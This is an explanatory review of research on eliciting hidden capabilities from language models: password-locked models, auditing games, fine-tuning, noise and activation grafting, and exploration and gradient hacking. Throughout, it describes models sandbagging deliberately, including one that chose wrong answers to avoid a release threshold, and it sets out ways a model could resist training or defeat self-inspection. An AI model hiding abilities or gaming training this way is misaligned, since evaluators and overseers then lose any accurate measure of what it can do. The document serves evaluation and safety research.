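With enough good demonstrations, on inputs similar to those in the test, Shlegeris and Stastny argue that fine-tuning guarantees a certain level of performance:

score after training ≥ the lower of (level demonstrated, level the model can imitate)

In their chess example, a model plays badly on purpose, and evaluators fine-tune it on moves by grandmasters, whose rating is around 2,500. If it then plays at 1,900, its ability to imitate limited its play, and its true strength before training was probably below grandmaster level. If it plays at 2,500, the demonstrations may have limited its play, and the model could already have been stronger than any human player.

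If training has stopped a model from underperforming at chess, a chess test will measure its real ability, whether or not the model still underperforms at other tasks.

The guarantee is most useful when people can demonstrate the level of ability that would be dangerous. Experts can demonstrate many of the steps towards an existing weapon, so a model that still fails after training on their work probably lacks those skills. Because no one can demonstrate how to make a weapon that has never been made, Anthropic's published negative findings about novel weapons need other support, such as the model's failure on easier steps that the work would require.

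### From a failed run to a missing ability

Clymer breaks the inference from failed training to inability into a chain of claims. Evaluators have one set of tasks for training and another for the final test, and they need to argue that:

1. if the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks;
2. underperforming on the training tasks raises the error or lowers the reward;
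3. where it does, training removes the underperformance, so that the final score is close to what the model would achieve in use.

There is good reason to expect the last claim to hold for a simple habit. "Do not refuse" is a short rule, and developers have found that a handful of examples can stop a model from refusing. "Do not fail on purpose" seems just as short, so a handful of examples may be enough to teach it too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports similar results for models built to hide abilities, where a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the abilities out.

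Fine-tuning does not have to bring out a model's full ability for evaluators to rule out a dangerous level of it. If a model would be dangerous at a 60% success rate and scores 5% after training, the evaluators can have missed much of its ability and still be right that it falls below that level. If it scores 55%, they have almost no margin for error.

Clymer also describes an easier method, which is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, a version that developers have trained to comply with every request. This general training should remove reluctance that shows up across many tasks, including most refusals, as long as it includes some dangerous requests. But it may not remove underperformance on one carefully chosen task, so a developer who relies on a helpful-only model must also argue that such selective underperformance is unlikely.

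### When training fails without sabotage

Hubinger named gradient hacking as the main threat to supervised fine-tuning. Clymer worries more about mundane problems, most of which could affect even an honest model.

Suppose that evaluators randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. The test set includes collusion, meaning secret cooperation with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. Clymer worries that the model may be sandbagging only on collusion, in which case training on the other five tasks did not address the sandbagging. But a weakness that isn't deliberate would have the same effect. The model might have learned to imitate people, and so respond to a request to collude as an ordinary person would, without working out how it could do so.

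With ten tasks, a weakness confined to one of them has a 50% chance of never appearing in training. Hundreds of different collusion tasks would solve this, but someone has to write them, and supervised fine-tuning needs a worked answer for each. Even with a large training set, training may not correct a model that underperforms on one task in a thousand, because doing so hardly changes the average error.

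Human demonstrations can even push a model in the wrong direction. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the people who took the test. Supervised fine-tuning on the human attempts would penalize most of those extra checks. Shlegeris and Stastny make the same point about hacking, arguing that a model that cannot learn to hack as people do might still succeed by dividing up the work in its own way. This also weakens the chess inference, because failing to imitate grandmasters is evidence of weak play only if the model has no better method of its own.

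RL is the natural remedy because it rewards results and leaves the method open, but there can be too many methods to search. For example, there are countless ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and a model may be good at only a few. People may not know which ones, and random attempts may never find them.

The format of the prompt can matter even after fine-tuning. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, Chapman (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chess games either as a single prompt containing the whole game so far in standard notation or as a conversation with each move in a separate message. Chapman fine-tuned the model in both formats on the best of several moves the model itself had suggested. Afterward, small differences in the wording of the instructions mostly stopped mattering, but the gap between the two formats remained. A sister model that OpenAI had trained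 to continue text made illegal moves in about 0.25% of its moves as Black and 0.1% as White, and none of the fine-tuned versions was as reliable.

Chapman first published the post under the title "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation". Readers objected that this was too strong. They pointed out that there might have been too few examples, that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might change only a small part of the model, and that GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a huge amount of chess in exactly the notation that worked best. One reader also asked whether training on expert moves would have closed the gap. This matters because Chapman's method trained the model only on moves it already produced, so it shared one of RL's main weaknesses. The post now has a narrower title. It is good evidence that one reasonable-looking fine-tuning run can miss an ability, but much weaker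 evidence that a determined effort would miss it.

Abilities that training did not directly produce, such as the month-long learning described earlier, are harder to rule out. The usual way to train a model for such learning traces each error back through every step that led to it, and over very long sequences this often fails to find good weights. With RL, a thousand attempts at a month-long task take a thousand months of the model's working time, and each attempt may give only a single number to learn from. Evaluators who haven't carried out this training know little about what abilities it would bring out.

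### Teaching a skill by accident

All these failures make a model look weaker than it is. Fine-tuning can also make the original model look stronger than it was, by teaching it something new. Clymer describes a model that evades safety tests by behaving badly only when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Evaluators could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to do this, but they would learn nothing about whether GPT-2 was a threat.

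Fine-tuning may teach a model a skill it lacked, leading evaluators to overestimate what it could do before. When setting an upper limit on ability, overestimating is safer than underestimating. If the model still fails after training that might have taught it the skill, it almost certainly could not have succeeded before. But teaching the skill can cause false alarms. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and fine-tuning brings it out in 285 of them. If the training also teaches the ability to half of the other 700, evaluators get 635 alarms, of which 350 are false. They miss 15 dangerous models, the same number as if the training had taught nothing, but a developer might delay hundreds of harmless models or add expensive safeguards to them.

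The false alarms slightly weaken a negative result as evidence that a model lacks the ability. Without accidental teaching, 715 models would have failed the test, and 15 of them, about 2%, would have had the ability. With accidental teaching, only 365 fail, and the same 15 make up about 4%. Training that teaches the ability to every model produces no negative results.

When fine-tuning has taught the model a new skill, detecting that skill is a false alarm only if the worry is what the model might do by itself. If the weights are published, a criminal can teach the model the same skill, so the risk then depends on how much training that takes.

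Evaluators can reduce false alarms by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, so that what the model learns in training isn't enough for a high test score. But then the model may underperform only on the test, in which case the first claim in Clymer's chain is false. Evaluators can also limit how much training can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights hold as much information as 200 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the improvement must have come from something already in the model.

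### OpenAI's test of its open model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could fine-tune it for harmful purposes. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to do this themselves (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

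They used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To improve its ability in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. Some of these asked it to find mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory instructions. The graders knew what the mistakes were, so they could check the model's answers. They trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles.

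The fine-tuned versions performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers also concluded that the model "did not reach High capability" even after this training.

This negative result about capability is unusually complete. It specifies the tasks, the methods and the attacker's budget, and it includes training aimed at the dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues also list ways their search may have fallen short, which are mostly the ordinary failures described above. Their training datasets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. An attacker might also get further by training the model on dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had removed from its original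 training data, because RL is better at improving how a model uses knowledge than at giving it new knowledge.

### How developers word their negatives in 2026

The claims developers make in their more recent reports vary in strength. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

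Other findings that a model lacks an ability come from comparing it with another model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison saves a great deal of work, but the conclusion depends on Mythos 5 itself being below the threshold and on Anthropic having brought out the two models' abilities about equally well.

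Anthropic has tested helpful-only versions of its models for the ability to run influence operations. In July, it found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed" to run an operation on its own. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Evaluators can hardly check whether the model would have persuaded real people, for the same ethical reasons that stop them from releasing a pathogen.

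A helpful-only result also needs evidence that the model was not selectively holding back. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model look for refusals and deliberate mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, some of them from a helpful-only version. Anthropic called this check "lightweight" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). It can catch a model that writes about failing on purpose, but could easily miss one that gives a plausible wrong answer without comment.

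In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of its coming model Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model had reached this level. Evaluators can check whether a model has broken into a protected test system, so enough verified successes can establish that it has the ability, even if the search that found them was poor.

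## Experiments on recovering deliberately hidden abilities

To find out how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need models that definitely have one. Few natural cases are known, and an evaluator who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the ability is absent or was missed. Researchers therefore build test models, such as *password-locked models*, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and behave like a weaker model otherwise. The model's score with the password shows that it has the ability. Evaluators who don't know the password then try to bring the ability out by other means, and the researchers compare the two scores.

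A convenient measure is the share of the hidden performance that the evaluators get back:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning without the password raises the score to 50%, the fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. This share can exceed 100%, because fine-tuning sometimes raises a model's score above what it gets with the password.

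### One good demonstration

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two co-authors introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They locked models with about seven billion weights on four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, without using the password, and tested them on new problems.

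On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred. This is probably because each long answer gives the model more to learn from. A worked solution to a coding problem contains hundreds of small, competent choices, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, which a model can simply memorize.

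With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to their scores with the password on every task except explaining faulty code. On that task, a large gap remained no matter how many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used. They suspect that the model could not imitate the reference explanations well, because it had learned its hidden skill through a form of reinforcement learning and had become better at the task than training on those explanations could make it. When they used explanations from the unlocked model instead, they recovered almost all of the performance. An evaluator can't do this in practice, because a model that was hiding the skill wouldn't write such explanations on request.

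These results support the premise that gradient descent moves a model towards success on tasks where people can demonstrate it. They also show that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the task. Four examples would be enough for a good search on a coding task but not on a multiple-choice test.

### Weaker teachers, and none

Good demonstrations may not exist for the abilities that worry evaluators most. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues took their demonstrations from Llama 7B, which was weaker than the models they were trying to unlock. After training, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B, perhaps because they could not easily be trained to reproduce all of its mistakes. But they often scored far below their results with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

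For a safety report in 2024, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to bring out its abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that if Claude 3 had been hiding more skill than the earlier model had, the demonstrations might have left some of it hidden.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one version, they had a locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faulty code, provided the locked model was good enough to begin with. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because there was almost never a correct solution to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered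 nothing.

Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Such demonstrations can be enough to produce the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs.

Even so, the reinforcement learning results probably overstate how well the method works. The locked models imitated weak models that had some training on the strong model's answers, so those weak models' attempts contained traces of the right approach. A model that hides an ability for other reasons might leave no such traces.

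### The auditing game

In these first experiments, the people trying to unlock the models knew that something was hidden, whereas evaluators of a new model don't know whether anything is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested that harder situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Over two rounds, one team prepared ten models, including some that hid abilities. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were hiding abilities, and on which tests.

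The first round was a rehearsal with simple models. Reading transcripts let the investigators catch one of the two models that were hiding abilities. They became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest models.

The second round was much harder. Two models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking puzzles that involved using software tools. The other three were honest, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

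The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune. Their stated suspicion that each model was hiding something changed as follows:

| Model | Truth | Suspicion before fine-tuning | Suspicion after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hides many abilities | 25% | 96% |
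| Oak | Hides hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before fine-tuning, the investigators were right about one model in five. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also misjudged honest models such as Yew, a small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The investigators could compare Yew with an ordinary copy of the same small model that they knew was honest, but they expected more of Yew because it looked bigger, and they mistook its weakness for deceit. The game's rules may have exaggerated these percentages, since winning required at least 90% suspicion of every guilty model and at most 50% of every honest one.

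Fine-tuning did far better at recovering abilities than the verdicts suggest. For each test, the investigators took one transcript in which Anthropic's Claude solved a problem, trained the model being tested on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's score rose above its password score on every test they tried. They ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking transcript. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score on the puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points.

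Oak's password raises the same score by only 13 points. A single demonstration therefore recovered the hidden ability and added to it, either by teaching the model or by bringing out skill that the password does not unlock. The extra gain does no harm when setting an upper limit on Oak's ability, but it would have led an evaluator to overestimate how much Oak was hiding.

Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the investigators still believed it was hiding ability there. The small honest Llama model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models improved to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Some of the smaller gains may also reflect luck, since choosing the best of several versions usually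 raises a score a little.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it. A developer can defend the claim that a model lacks an ability without determining whether the model was hiding it, as long as training would have brought the ability out. But the same training provides little evidence about whether the model had been deceiving its evaluators, which is closer to a question about motives.

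### Unlocking one skill through another

Writing demonstrations for every dangerous task is slow, so it would help if unlocking one skill unlocked the rest. The 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, which gave each model 512 demonstrations from a single area, were encouraging. Training on one branch or difficulty level of mathematics recovered performance across all of them. When a model's code and mathematics abilities were both locked, training on one also improved the other. Training on one area mostly helped the others even when each had its own password. Results on MMLU were less consistent and depended on the subject.

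One explanation is that a model represents "give the correct answer" more prominently than "give the correct answer in biology", so encouraging one also encourages the other. One exception was that demonstrations from a subject Greenblatt and colleagues had not locked were not very effective.

Cedar behaved like the 2024 models. Training it on one science transcript raised its hacking score by 17 points and its noughts-and-crosses score by 41. Unlike Cedar, Oak did not improve on the hacking puzzles when the investigators trained it on reasoning and coding problems, so they wrongly became less suspicious of it. Oak gained 35 points only after they trained it on a hacking puzzle.

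Oak underperforms on the test tasks but not on the training tasks, so it is the kind of model that Clymer's first claim has to exclude. Its example suggests that evaluators who want to rule out a hidden hacking ability should train the model on hacking.

General training in obedience did not help either. Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak got better at the tests, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden abilities this way, possibly because their training examples were closer to the tests. The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on helpful-only models. Oak's failure to improve was perhaps predictable, since it held back on one narrow task, but Cedar held back on many and did not improve either.

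### When a prompt beats fine-tuning

In the experiments so far, fine-tuning on the right task has recovered the hidden abilities. But *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports two password-locked models on which it did badly. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues had built and released both models for an earlier comparison of elicitation methods. One started from the basic version of Mistral and the other from a version trained to follow instructions.

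An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated both models. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, left them with accuracies of 28% and 18% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less computing power, gave 39% and 21%. Putting five correctly answered questions in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, and *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it, gave 57% and 50%.

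The comparison doesn't list the models' scores with the password, so the accuracies don't show what share of the hidden ability was recovered. The models were certainly hiding some ability, though. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*) recovered 94% and 99% of the gap in locked Mistral models from the same release by changing the models' internal activity.

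Too few demonstrations may explain much of the failure. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they used a similar number here, the result would fit the 2024 finding that removing a multiple-choice lock takes a few hundred. The large differences between runs also suggest that there were too few demonstrations. On the first Mistral model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% over five attempts, plus or minus 17 points.

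Their other experiments make this explanation more plausible. They studied models that had no lock and were simply instructed to answer wrongly. Fine-tuning one of these, Qwen3-32B, on four demonstrations gave an average MMLU score of 64%, with a spread of 19 points. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 74% and the spread 2 points. An evaluator with four demonstrations could easily have had an unlucky run and reported that the model was weak.

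No method worked best on every model. On a larger Mistral model with the same kind of instruction, five examples in the prompt lowered the MMLU score from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised it to 68%. Evaluators therefore have reason to try several methods and count the best score. Prompting and fine-tuning failed on different models here, so using both should miss less than using either alone.

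### Adding noise

Fine-tuning and example prompts both need correct answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs only a way to score the model. They added small random numbers to the model's weights and tested it again. This noise should make an ordinary model worse. If a model is holding back, the noise might disrupt the suppression before it disrupts the ability, so the score might rise.

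Researchers tried about a hundred strengths of noise with each of five random patterns and recorded the best result. One password-locked model improved to five times its original score on school mathematics, and another to about three times its score on questions about hazardous knowledge. With the password in the prompt, the same models hardly improved.

Later tests of adding noise were much less favourable. Le and colleagues tried it on eleven password-locked models and recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap. Niyigaba and colleagues got about 16% accuracy with it on both locked Mistral models, the worst result of any method they tried. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak. The best noisy version scored on average 1.09 times the original on tests where the models were hiding ability, and 1.04 times on tests where they were not. That difference is too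 small to identify a particular model as hiding ability.

Part of the disagreement comes from how results are reported. Suppose a model scores 4% when locked and 60% with the password. If noise raises its score to 20%, the score has risen fivefold, but the evaluators have recovered only 29% of what was hidden. Differences in reporting can't explain recoveries close to zero, so the method's success probably also depends on the particular lock. A rise under noise is a good reason to investigate a model further, but the absence of a rise is almost no evidence that nothing is hidden.

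### Copying an honest state of mind

Le and colleagues use a more precise intervention, which they call *reference-grafting*. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activation*. They record the activations on about 40 questions twice, once while the model answers honestly and once while it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*, which they scale to length 1. The honest recordings also give a typical position along that direction, *t*. Then, while the locked model answers new questions, they replace its activation *h* at a few chosen layers with

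*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t**v*

The first subtraction removes the model's current position along the direction, and the last term replaces it with the honest position. The rest of the activation and the weights stay the same.

In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the honest state was at +68. As Le and colleagues moved the position from the locked state to the honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. This threshold may explain why earlier attempts to unlock models by nudging their activations failed, since a push that stops short of it has almost no effect.

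Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap on school science questions across the eleven locked models, which came from three families and had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Grafting also worked on three models with locked coding ability, but it recovered only 39% of the gap on a fourth, general-purpose model.

Honest recordings are hard to get without the password, and an evaluator who has the password doesn't need grafting. Le and colleagues found that recordings from one subject work on another. They recovered about 90% of a model's hidden knowledge of hazardous topics using a handful of unlocked answers about school science, but only about 28% without using the password. The recordings also have to come from a model that is holding back for the same reason. When they took a direction from a model instructed to fail and used it on a model with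 a trained lock, they recovered roughly nothing.

Fine-tuning, the method evaluators trust most, also failed on one kind of model. Le and colleagues added *circuit-breaking* to a locked model, a form of training that disrupts its internal activity whenever the password is absent. Grafting made the model slightly worse (a recovery of −11%), and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The ability was still there, since the model scored within 4 percentage points of the original when given the password.

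Attempts to recover the hidden ability do not always fail, however. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned the two circuit-broken Mistral models from Hofstätter's release and reached 58% accuracy on one but 29% on the other. The measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. Le and colleagues grafted a released circuit-broken model, and its choice of answer letters suggested a recovery of 89%. But much of the text it wrote freely was nonsense, and they put the real recovery at 35%.

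### Planted locks and natural ones

These experiments measure how often elicitation misses an ability that researchers hid, but developers want to know how often it would miss one that a model hides of its own accord. In the Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Clymer raises the objection that models built to underperform may not resemble models that underperform naturally.

Hidden abilities would probably be harder to recover in natural cases. A password lock is a simple rule, while a model with its own reasons for failing might respond to many features of its situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they had given their models extra training in the skills they then hid, which may have made those skills unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with a model of 18 million weights, they compared a lock added after training with one present from the start. The lock present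 from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo, though the number was still small.

A password-locked model also does not try to keep its lock during further training, because nothing in its original training gives it a reason to. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which recognised that it was being trained might answer well during training, to avoid further changes, and continue to underperform elsewhere.

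Natural cases might be easier to notice in other ways. Cedar and Oak had their underperformance built in, so they did not need to reason about it. Current models might have to work out in writing when to fail and how to do so convincingly, and someone could read that reasoning.

Tice and colleagues provide an example between the two. They told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, to do its best on school mathematics. In the test files, it found a developer's note that the company would not release a model that did too well. It then solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, although nobody had told or trained it to fail. In one transcript, it wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay within the safe range. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

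Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model hiding an ability for a reason of its own, although the researchers wrote the note and made sure the model read it. Elicitation recovered everything, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used one model and 30 problems, and the two perfect scores were the best of about five hundred noisy versions. When the note instead said that the company would not release a model that did badly, the best noisy version still improved by about 7%, which suggests how much picking the best result can add.

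Clymer answers the objection by arguing that varied test models help, because a method that recovers abilities from models that hide them in many different ways is more likely to work when a model hides them in a way nobody has tried. The experiments support the need for variety. Researchers would have concluded that training on one task unlocks the others if they had studied only models like Cedar, and they would not have seen fine-tuning stall on a circuit-broken model if they had studied only plain password locks.

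The experiments have also had little variety, since most of the test models have some kind of password. Le and colleagues trained a few models without one, using reinforcement learning to make them fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when those models had to pick an answer, but when they trained a similar model to write its answers freely, grafting failed in three of four runs.

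The small number of models also limits the conclusions. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the gap on all eleven of Le and colleagues' ordinary locked models. But if its true miss rate on such models were 24%, it would still succeed on all eleven about 5% of the time, so eleven successes are too few to confidently rule out a miss rate that high. With that miss rate, an evaluator who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden ability, then fine-tuned the model and found nothing, should still put the chance at about 9%. Lowering the limit on the miss rate to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, on models different enough to count as separate tests.

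Even 59 successes would give the miss rate only for the mixture of locks that the researchers chose to build. On plain locks with good demonstrations of the same task, it looks low. On Oak with demonstrations of other tasks, or on some circuit-broken models, fine-tuning recovers little or nothing. Nobody knows which of these a model that hid its abilities unprompted would most resemble. Evaluators can at least measure how their methods do on each kind, and add new kinds as people think of them. The main results so far are these:

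| Experiment | Models and tasks | Method and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Locked 7-billion-weight models; code and mathematics | Fine-tuning, often one good demonstration | Most of the gap |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Locked Mistral 7B; MMLU | Fine-tuning, a few hundred correct answers | Most of the gap |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | The same four tasks | Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Part of the gap, however many answers |
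| Greenblatt and colleagues | Locked models; code and explaining faulty code | Reinforcement learning, 32,000 scored attempts | Most of the gap, if the starting level was high enough |
| Taylor and colleagues | Cedar; several tests | Fine-tuning, one demonstration of the same test | More than the whole gap |
| Taylor and colleagues | Oak; hacking puzzles | Fine-tuning, one demonstration of the same test | 35 points gained, where the password adds 13 |
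| Taylor and colleagues | Oak; hacking puzzles | Fine-tuning, one demonstration of another test | Almost nothing |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Two locked Mistral models; multiple choice | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 18–39% accuracy |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | The same two models | Prefilling, or five examples in the prompt | 50–58% accuracy |
| Le and colleagues | Eleven locked models; school science | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90–103% of the gap |
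| Le and colleagues | The same eleven models | Grafting, about 40 pairs of recordings | 94–101% of the gap |
| Le and colleagues | The same eleven models | Noise | 0–3% of the gap |
| Le and colleagues | Their own circuit-broken model | Fine-tuning; grafting | At most 19% of the gap; −11% |
| Tice and colleagues | Two locked 7-billion-weight models; mathematics and hazardous knowledge | Noise, no demonstrations | Three to five times the locked score |
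| Tice and colleagues | Mistral Large, not told to fail; 30 mathematics problems | Noise, no demonstrations | From 67% to 100% correct |

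## Exploration hacking and gradient hacking

Unlike a password-locked model, a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might interfere with its training. Hubinger named two ways it could do this: exploration hacking during RL, and gradient hacking when the training examples are fixed. If a model did either, we could no longer assume that gradient descent moves it towards success, so we could not infer from failed training that it lacks the ability.

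RL trains a model on its own attempts, so the model can affect the outcome through what it writes. In supervised fine-tuning, the target answers are fixed, so the model would have to change the gradient that a given answer produces. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes this as an agent inside the network reshaping the loss surface that gradient descent moves down, which already incorporates the training data.

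### Keeping successes out of the data

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* defines exploration hacking as deliberately giving very low probability to some actions that would perform very well, so that RL never samples and reinforces them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition with two conditions. First, on a sizable share of the training prompts, the model almost never produces the attempts that the developers want. Second, the model still has the ability, because it succeeds on a similar prompt or because a model with nearly the same weights succeeds.

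Neither condition includes a motive, although Jang and colleagues' informal definition requires the model to act strategically. An honest model that plays chess well in one format and badly in another might come close to meeting both conditions. Whether or not the model was acting strategically, evaluators would make the same mistake of concluding from a stalled run that it lacks an ability it has.

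A model that hacks exploration by avoiding success completely must be very consistent. To have a 95% chance of no successes in a million attempts, it must succeed less than about once in 20 million attempts. Jang and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require avoiding success completely, in which the reward rises and then levels off below the model's real ability. This is harder to notice than a flat reward curve because it looks like training that has reached the model's limit.

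Tasks are exposed to exploration hacking when people can check them but not perform them, because every success then has to come from the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learned of an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system from its original training data. Evaluators reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine, but the training does almost nothing if the model reliably avoids using the flaw. Carlsmith's *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* allows for rare exceptions, and this would be one.

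According to Redwood Research, exploration hacking is easy when the model already knows which action would earn the reward and that action is too different from the others for random variation to produce it. A model that doesn't know which of ten approaches works may find the right one by accident. It could avoid this by sticking to one approach, but then it would be failing to learn an ability rather than hiding one. Redwood Research is therefore less worried about models that refuse to learn new abilities than about models that hide abilities they already have. Unfortunately, evaluators of dangerous abilities mostly want to know what a model can already do.

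### Ways to force a success

Hubinger suggests in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that evaluators start with supervised fine-tuning on whatever weak examples people can write, then use RL to go further. Greenblatt and colleagues had some success with this order on password-locked models. To defeat this approach, a model would have to identify which problems people can write demonstrations for.

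A deceptive model could sometimes work out that people can't check what it reports about itself. Hubinger imagines training a model to inspect its own workings for signs of deception, using examples of deception only from other models. If the model is deceptive, it can infer that people have no example of its particular kind of deception, because otherwise they would have caught it. It can then safely report that it found none.

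Redwood Research also suggests letting several models attempt the same task. If one succeeds, its attempt becomes a demonstration for the rest, so the models would have to coordinate on what to avoid in order to resist training. This helps less when every model knows exactly which action to keep hidden. Jang and colleagues found that RL is harder to resist on tasks with many separate tests than on multiple-choice questions, because training can compare attempts that pass different numbers of tests.

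### What supervised fine-tuning recovered

Jang and colleagues showed that models trained to hide a tested ability could keep it hidden throughout RL, but that supervised fine-tuning then quickly restored it. On questions about hazardous biology, fine-tuning on 2,560 correct worked examples raised accuracy from 80.0% to 98.0% in 10 steps. In a coding setting, fine-tuning restored the ability within about 80 to 100 steps.

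The researchers call this a sense check and add that full correct examples may not exist in the cases that matter most. They suggest using examples from easier tasks or from weaker models that developers trust, but leave most of that to future work. Their coding result partly tests this suggestion, because the examples came from a smaller model and the researchers kept only the good ones. For a checkable task, a weaker model that sometimes succeeds can therefore replace a human expert, but not if only the strongest model has the ability.

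The RL result comes from models with 14 billion weights, all from one family and trained with a single RL algorithm. A stronger or longer run might have recovered more. The experiment shows that a model can withstand a serious RL run, which was previously a conjecture, but it gives no estimate of how often an ordinary model would.

Jang and colleagues also tested 12 leading models for such behaviour. They left files about a supposed training run where each model would find them, then asked it virology questions. A judge model classed between 18% and 23% of the responses as exploration hacking, with the higher figure when the files explained more. Such responses were rare when the researchers instead put minimal information in the model's instructions. The researchers conclude that current models do not exploration hack spontaneously, though 18% is not negligible. The tests involved no RL,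 so they help show whether a model would hold back, but not whether it could keep doing so under training.

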